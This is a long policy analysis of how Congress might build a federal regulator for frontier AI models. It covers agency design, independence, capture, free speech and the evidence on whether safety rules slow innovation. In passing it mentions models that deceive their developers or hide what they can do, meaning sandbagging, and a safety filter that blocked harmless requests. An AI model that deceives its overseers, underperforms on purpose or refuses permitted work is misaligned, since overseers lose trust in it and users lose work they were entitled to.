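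The Energy Department has a different conflict of interest, because it promotes the use of AI in science. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it usually put promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

CISA knows the hospitals and utilities that an AI cyberattack would hit, so it is a good place to send urgent warnings. But it would have to build almost all of its expertise on pathogens and on models that deceive their developers.

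A new office in Commerce would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would have to start work while hiring its first employees. The July FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for the first rules leaves little time to hire them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010 with a guaranteed source of funds, took a year to open.

The most practical choice is probably to build the regulator around CAISI's staff and have the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories run classified tests for it, so that one office is responsible for the decision. The June executive order instead spreads the work across offices. For example, it directed Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws together, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).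 If those offices disagree about how urgent a flaw is, as the NSA seemed to disagree with others in December, companies will not know whose advice to follow.

### Whether expertise must come before a crisis

Bullock argues that the government should start building this expertise now, even if the first rules are modest. AI may have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. The country would then probably need complicated regulation that only the federal government could run, and no agency could learn to run it in a few days or months.

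Past emergencies partly support the last claim. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, and the agency hired more than 40,000 airport screeners within a year. But the cost of its recruiting contract rose from $104 million to about $740 million. Luggage screening also takes only weeks to learn, while few people can tell whether a frontier model is hiding what it can do, and AI companies pay most of those people far more than the government does.

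Britain's experience suggests that the US government can hire such people faster than Bullock implies. When Britain set up a frontier AI taskforce in 2023, the department responsible had one full-time researcher in the field. A year later the taskforce's successor had about 30 technical staff and had tested several companies' models. It had plenty of money, a well-connected chairman and permission to pay staff more than usual.

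But testing models is only part of a regulator's job. The American office would also need investigators, lawyers who could write rules that survive in court, and staff with security clearances, which can take many months to obtain. A reasonable guess is that all of this would take a year or two. That is faster than "years" of preparation, but too slow for an official who has to decide about a model this week.

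The government can also lose experts after hiring them. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers questioned the administration about the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed $325 million cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. The June order directed the government's personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force program. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked how officials expected to recruit technologists after firing so many.

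Congress has been hesitant about money too. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. An authorization only permits spending; Congress still has to provide the money in a separate law. The July FRONTIER Act dropped both provisions. Obernolte also proposed $100 million in an amendment to a separate bill that would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte withdrew the amendment because nobody knew exactly what the center would need, FedScoop reports, although the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. One subsection of the bill capped appointments under that subsection at 15 people. Obernolte's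 *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) proposed deleting the cap.

An office that cost $100 million a year would be worth its budget if it lowered the annual chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether an office achieves that, and this calculation leaves out the cost of its rules to companies. A skeptic might also worry that several hundred experts with little to do would look for things to regulate. Congress could reduce that risk by assigning them first to testing and incident investigation, which build the same skills without requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model.

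### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, Congress could make a regulator partly independent by putting several commissioners in charge and barring the president from firing them without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that option for most agencies on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed that protection from firing.

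The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them inside the agency, and suing them on the government's behalf. An AI regulator that licensed models or issued emergency orders would be using that power. Congress could still call it independent, but the president could almost certainly fire its leaders.

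The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. A board that only investigated incidents and published recommendations would have a better argument for protection from dismissal, since it would not regulate anyone, but the Court did not settle where executive power ends. The NTSB, the aviation accident board, is no longer a reliable example of a protected board, because President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

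Congress can still make political control harder. It can require Senate confirmation of commissioners, and a quorum or votes from both parties before a commission acts. It can also require public notice, written reasons and a record that a court can review. These procedures apply to the agency's decisions rather than to who may be fired, and the Supreme Court has never questioned them in general.

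Some of these protections could backfire. After the president fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board spent most of the year with too few members to decide cases. A president who wanted no AI regulation could disable a commission in the same way. Voting rules would also slow an emergency order. It would make more sense to let one official issue the first order and require a commission's approval only to renew it.

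### Who appoints the regulator

The July FRONTIER Act creates its regulator, the Under Secretary for AI Security, in a definition that says only that the Commerce Secretary appoints the official. The Senate would not vote on the choice, although it must confirm the president's choice for every other under secretary at Commerce. This is probably because the bill gives a more senior title to the job of CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would have appointed under the June draft.

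The November revision would require Senate confirmation for the post. Senators could question the nominee in public about ties to AI companies, and the nominee would have to explain in advance how they would handle a case like Anthropic's. The Senate rarely rejects nominees, but the prospect of a hearing discourages the weakest nominations.

The president could fire even a confirmed Under Secretary the day after an unwelcome decision, and the July bill does not try to prevent this. In theory, the July version leaves slightly more room for such protection, because the Court did not decide whether Congress can limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under another senior official. But earlier cases allowed such limits only for officers with narrow duties and no role in making policy, and an official who writes national rules would not fit that description.

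The November version is better, but a confirmation can take longer than the 180 days the July bill allows for the first rules. Congress should name someone to run the office in the meantime. Otherwise the new regulator might have an acting head for its first year, as CAISI did for much of 2026.

### Favoritism and political pressure

Companies would have reason to fear a regulator that the president controls. In one hypothetical from the Center for American Progress, officials let the Republican National Committee use a powerful new model before an election as a "trusted partner" but refuse the Democratic committee. In another, a president delays one company's model and approves a rival's because his family has invested in the rival. The June export controls on Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, make this concern plausible, although nobody has proved that the dispute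 influenced the controls.

A congressional override is the weakest of the safeguards the think tank proposes. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An order that expired after six months unless Congress extended it would be a stronger check, because the president would need Congress's help to keep the restriction. Published criteria that apply to every developer would help even more, since a company could then show a judge that officials had treated its competitor differently.

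Officials could also use their power to influence what models say. A president who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election might hint that a different answer would speed up approval. In 2024, in a case about the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a regulator may not threaten companies to punish someone's political speech. But a developer waiting for permission to sell a product worth billions might change the answers and never sue. Limiting officials' authority to catastrophic risks would offer some protection, as it would with corrective orders. Congress could also require officials to record every request to change a model and send the records to both parties' committee leaders.

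That rule would help reduce secrecy too. Officials could also publish which model they tested, when, for what kind of danger and whether it passed, and give the sensitive details only to Congress. The government already crash-tests cars and publishes the results. CAISI used to publish detailed findings as well, so not publishing now is a choice, which a statute could reverse.

### Capture by the companies

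A regulator can also become too friendly with the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. The risk is unusually high here because so few companies train frontier models, and they employ most of the people who understand them. CAISI also depends on their goodwill for access. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government in June may support useful research, but an office that needs that computing power will find it harder to criticize Anthropic.

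Evidence on officials who later work for industry is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI evaluator could likewise want to please a future employer by finding its model safe, or to impress all potential employers by discovering a flaw that everyone else missed.

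The usual safeguard is to ban staff from joining a regulated company for a year or two after they leave the office. A long ban would discourage many of the best candidates, especially young researchers who expect to return to industry. A one-year ban, with a rule against evaluating a recent or prospective employer, seems a reasonable balance. The office should also own or rent computing power so that it can check a company's results without the company's help.

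### First Amendment challenges

A developer could argue that restricting its model violates the right to free speech. American courts have treated computer code as speech since the 1990s, when programmers challenged export controls on encryption. But a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the government can regulate what code does, such as unlocking a copy-protected film, more easily than what it expresses. It is less clear whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected.

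The challenge would be strongest against requiring a license to publish weights, which resembles requiring government permission to publish a book. Courts are deeply suspicious of such requirements. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. Congress could borrow from that rule by setting short deadlines, placing the burden of proof on officials and guaranteeing quick review by a judge.

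Reporting duties are safer from legal challenge, but courts can still block them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law because it made social media companies explain their policies on subjects such as hate speech. A duty to report that thieves have copied a model's weights should be much easier to defend because it requires only a plain fact. A law becomes harder to defend the more it requires developers to give opinions about controversial content.

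### Europe's regulator

The European Union already has a regulator with many of the powers that American bills would create. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and order companies to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have it withdrawn, and fine companies. Developers' duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until that date. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in 12 days before the Commission's powers began.

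The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, roughly three times as many as CAISI's annual budget would pay for, though many worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the law. It is not an independent agency, and its leaders answer to politicians who also want a successful European AI industry and good trade relations with the United States.

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not announced any findings or fines. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company's announcement, and the Commission was still preparing a formal case 136 days after it. So a standing regulator with legal powers was no faster than a state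 attorney general using general law, at least in its first months.

The Commission may also lack the power to investigate the most important facts. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. The argument is strong for OpenAI's unreleased research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. An American statute that expressly covered internal use would avoid that dispute.

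## Whether safety rules slow or speed innovation

None of the leading frontier developers is European, and critics of regulation often blame Europe's rules for that. Adam Thierer, the R Street researcher who criticized Washington's informal licensing of models, has long argued that American internet companies pulled ahead because they could launch products without asking permission. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she puts more weight on Europe's divided market, scarce venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent.

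The EU's AI Act cannot explain Europe's lag behind the United States in AI, because American companies were already far ahead when the act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Older European rules may have contributed, but Europe and the United States differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to show how much. Studies of similar companies under different rules are more useful, and they suggest that a rule can slow innovation in some ways and speed it up in others.

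| Effect on innovation | How it works | Frontier rules most likely to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower: delay | A finished model waits for approval | Licensing |
| Slower: fixed costs | A small company pays nearly as much as a large one for the same paperwork | Audits and safety frameworks |
| Slower: uncertainty | Companies postpone investment until they know what officials want | Vague duties and unpublished criteria |
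| Slower: avoidance | Companies stay below a threshold or leave a risky business | Size thresholds and liability |
| Faster: trust | Cautious customers buy once an outsider has checked the product | Published audits |
| Faster: one standard | Developers design for one set of rules | A clear national law |
| Faster: fewer accidents | The industry avoids the harsher rules that follow a disaster | Safety duties and emergency orders |
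| Faster: safety technology | Developers pay for better monitoring and containment | Safety duties and liability |

### Companies that stay below a threshold

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen) tested whether companies innovate less to avoid reaching that size. The share of companies that innovate dropped sharply just below the threshold. Those companies might have differed in other ways, so the economists also looked at how companies responded when demand rose in their export markets. Companies usually innovated more, but those just short of 50 employees increased their innovation by much less.

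The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total cost. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits, reduce innovation by 5.7% and lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 30 years, the slower growth would leave the economy about 3% smaller than without the rules. These totals depend on the model's assumptions, while the drop near the threshold is visible in the data. Small improvements declined but radical inventions did not, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a large gain in return.

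These were labor rules, but the July FRONTIER Act has thresholds too. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit, to avoid every duty in the bill. The revenue thresholds are less likely to limit growth, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid paying for assessors. The 40 assessors in the earlier example would cost $20 million a year, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company that has just reached $5 billion.

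### Europe's privacy law

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a much larger effect from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the apps that were never released included some that would have been hits. They estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

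A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that the drop came instead from Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. More than half a million apps had gone by the end of April, before the law took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group, partly because the law applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based.

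Their own survey of 650 German app developers suggests a smaller effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true figures may be higher. The law probably did discourage some new apps, but the store data cannot separate its effect from Google's.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024), a later study with a better comparison, also found a negative effect. It used a cloud company's records to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison suggests they would have without it. These figures measure the use of data, which is only indirectly related to innovation.

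Small companies had reason to complain about privacy rules, because a privacy lawyer costs a two-person app developer about as much as it costs a large company. The leading federal AI bills put their costliest duties on companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The privacy studies are therefore a better guide to what would happen if Congress extended those duties to the thousands of smaller companies that build products on frontier models than to the effects of the bills as written.

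### Lawsuits over medical devices

Liability can drive a company out of a risky business even if the company did nothing wrong. In the 1980s DuPont supplied material to Vitek, which made jaw implants that failed. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. Other large suppliers saw the risk and stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents on implants, excluding the kinds at the center of the lawsuits, fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

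The suppliers left because implants brought them little revenue and a large risk. An AI auditor that could owe billions after a disaster would be in a similar position. This comparison supports some limit on lawsuits against verification organizations, though not necessarily one as strict as the FRONTIER Act's.

Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself seem to harm innovation less. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and they found no drop in the company's patents or its applications for other types of product. Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits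 were also safer than earlier ones.

Less liability can mean less innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments in states that had capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering. Doctors who fear lawsuits have more reason to buy safer equipment, which gives manufacturers more reason to invent it.

### Porter's hypothesis

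In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. He reasoned that pollution is often a sign of waste, so a rule against it may lead managers to savings they had overlooked. Many economists were skeptical, because a company that wants to make money should find such savings without a law.

Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish three versions of the claim:

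- **Weak:** rules lead companies to invent more of the technology that helps them comply.
- **Strong:** those inventions save or earn companies more than the rules cost them.
- **Narrow:** rules that set a goal and let companies choose the method produce more innovation than rules that dictate the method.

The weak version has good support. The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, covered only companies with a large enough plant, so researchers could compare nearly 3,500 covered companies with more than 4,000 similar ones outside it. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the market increased low-carbon innovation among the covered companies by up to 10%, without reducing their patents on other technology. However, those companies produced only about a tenth of Europe's low-carbon innovation, according to the London School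 of Economics' *Has the EU ETS induced low-carbon innovation?*, so the increase for Europe as a whole was only about 1%.

The evidence for the strong version is weaker. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, in which environmental rules led to profitable inventions but still cost companies more than the inventions earned. Some of the gains may take time to appear. In a study of Quebec manufacturers, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but later gains had more than made up the loss by the fourth.

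Later findings are similar. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed 84 highly cited studies and found that researchers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the other two much more often. But *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), which combined results from 58 papers, found that flexible rules can encourage green innovation.

If AI follows the same pattern, safety rules will lead to better monitoring tools and sealed test environments, but companies will probably not recover the full cost. Anthropic's new filter for Fable, which also blocked more harmless requests, fits this prediction. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks are fairly flexible because developers choose their own methods. A law that prescribed a particular monitoring tool would probably be outdated within a year.

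### Whether safety rules raise demand

Supporters of regulation sometimes cite early air travel as a case where safety rules helped an industry grow. Many aviation companies wanted the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licenses for pilots and inspections of aircraft, because they thought crashes were scaring customers away. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and well over 100,000 in 1929. But Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 had made flying fashionable, the Post Office was paying airlines to carry mail, and aircraft were improving. Passenger numbers alone can't show how much the rules contributed, so this evidence is weak.

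Economists have measured a similar effect more carefully in restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell slightly at those with a C. Clean restaurants benefited because customers could see their grades, so a confidential AI audit would not have the same effect.

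Medicine offers some support too. Galasso and Luo's 2024 paper cites Grennan and Town's finding that stricter testing of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, encouraged doctors to use them by easing concerns about their quality. It also cites evidence that public alarm can lead to safer technology. After news reports that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation, manufacturers innovated more, especially in features that reduce the dose.

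It is unclear whether distrust is slowing AI adoption. Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne and her colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI, and 70% thought it needed regulation, yet about two-thirds already used it regularly. Safety rules may matter more to hospitals and banks, which must justify purchases to their own regulators.

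An accident can do more damage to a company than an audit would. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and officials said one reason was that the company had withheld information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after investing more than $10 billion.

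Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, still kept its permits and expanded after the accident. Other developers might fare worse after a frontier AI disaster, because their models have similar abilities and officials might restrict them before finding out whether they have the same fault. The strict drug law that Congress passed in 1962 after thalidomide applied to every manufacturer.

### What a delay costs

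Delay is the easiest drawback of safety rules to calculate. METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

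If a review holds every model for L months, the models that customers can use are behind the newest ones by a factor of

2^(L/3.6)

The table applies this formula to several lengths of review.

| Length of review | How far behind customers' models are | Their task length when the newest model reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 25 hours |
| 30 days, the maximum in the June executive order | 1.2 times | 22 hours |
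| 90 days, the maximum in an early draft of the order | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 10 months, the FDA's usual target for a new drug | 6.9 times | 4 hours |

A safety review of fixed length delays each model's release but does not slow the rate at which the models on sale improve. Under a 30-day review, a model ready on March 1 would reach customers on March 31, and one ready on June 1 would reach them on July 1. Each model arrives 30 days late, so the time between releases stays the same.

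A rule that slowed research itself, even slightly, would eventually delay models more than a 30-day review would, because the delay would keep growing. Suppose extra work for researchers lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4. Models would be a month behind after ten months, 3.6 months behind after three years, and six months behind after five.

A review before release would have little effect on research, because developers could use a new model internally while officials tested it. Requiring the review before internal use could slow research, since AI now does part of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research probably accounts for most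 of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

Suppose a developer takes four months to build each model and needs the finished one to start on the next. If a rule made the developer wait a month before using each new model internally, the cycle would grow to five months and progress would slow by a fifth. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. People who want limits on how fast capabilities grow, like those in the SAFE AI Act draft, would see this slowdown as the purpose of the rule.

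A release review could also cause growing delays if the office fell behind. If developers submitted 40 models and updates a year and officials could review only 30, ten would be waiting at the end of the first year. A new application would then wait four months before its review began, and the wait would grow by another four months every year.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of METR's measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried different assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, a ten-month review would leave customers behind by a factor of between 5.8 and 8.5.

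Those multiples are harder to interpret, because a model that can handle tasks seven times as long is not necessarily seven times as valuable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse on work that requires judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

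Estimating the cost of a delay in dollars makes it easier to compare with the benefits of a review. Customers can still use the previous model during a review, so they lose only the improvement. If a new model is worth $5 billion a year more to them than the old one, a 30-day review costs about $410 million and a ten-month review about $4.2 billion. To justify those costs, the 30-day review would have to lower the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points, and the ten-month review by more than 8 points. A reduction of more than 8 points is plausible only for a very dangerous model.

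### Compliance costs and releases so far

The paperwork required by the state laws costs much less than a long delay. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of many AI bills, used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with a draft of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and less afterward. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, but even ten times that amount would be only about 0.2% of a developer's annual spending of $3.3 billion.

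Larger European estimates provide little evidence about frontier models because they mostly concern a different part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring software. In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission that compliance could raise the cost of such a system by up to about 17%. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, used their work to predict that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Renda's team objected that the 17% applied only to companies with no existing quality controls, and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

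The most direct measurement of how an AI restriction affects users comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first study, of about 8,000 users, Italian output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. Their larger study, of more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done.

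Programmers depend on AI much more now than they did during the Italian block, so the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June may have been more disruptive. Both resulted from sudden orders, however, so they provide little evidence of how a predictable safety duty would affect innovation.

California's SB 53 is closer to what Congress is considering. California companies continued to release more capable models throughout 2026, the law's first year in force. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of its own standards rather than a state law. But SB 53 requires little, and nobody can observe how fast California companies would have progressed without it. One year of data from a handful of companies is too little to measure an effect on releases or investment.

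### Competition with China

Thierer and other critics of regulation worry that strict American rules would let China take the lead. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued the opposite in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), because they thought Chinese developers were further behind than many Americans believed, relied heavily on American research and chips, and had to cope with their government's censorship. Chinese companies have since become much stronger competitors, which weakens the first of these points.

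The size of the American lead over China determines how long the United States could delay releasing new models without falling behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the average lead, while a ten-month review would eliminate it, and Chinese companies could then sell better models than Americans could buy from their own developers.

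That comparison covers only models on the market. American developers would still have their newer models and could share them with the government and with companies that defend networks. Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones would also wait longer for new material, so a delay in American releases might slow them down a little.

Since August 2023, China has generally required companies that offer generative AI to its public to assess the technology's security and register it with the government. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political, and requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out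 the month before.

China's requirement for approval before public release did not prevent its developers from catching up. This does not prove that an American license would be harmless, because the Chinese rules mainly control what chatbots say and do not cover research inside a company. Chinese officials have also worried about slowing their industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has described how they softened the 2023 rules after Chinese researchers and companies objected to a strict draft.

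Access to chips probably affects the AI race with China more than a few weeks of review. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was American restrictions on advanced chips, not money. A thief who copied an American model's weights could also erase much of the United States' lead in a day, so rules that made developers protect their weights better could help preserve it.

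The worry about China counts most against rules that delay American research. A 30-day review of releases would not delay research, but a strict limit on internal use could. Chinese developers would then gain on American ones every month unless China adopted a similar limit.
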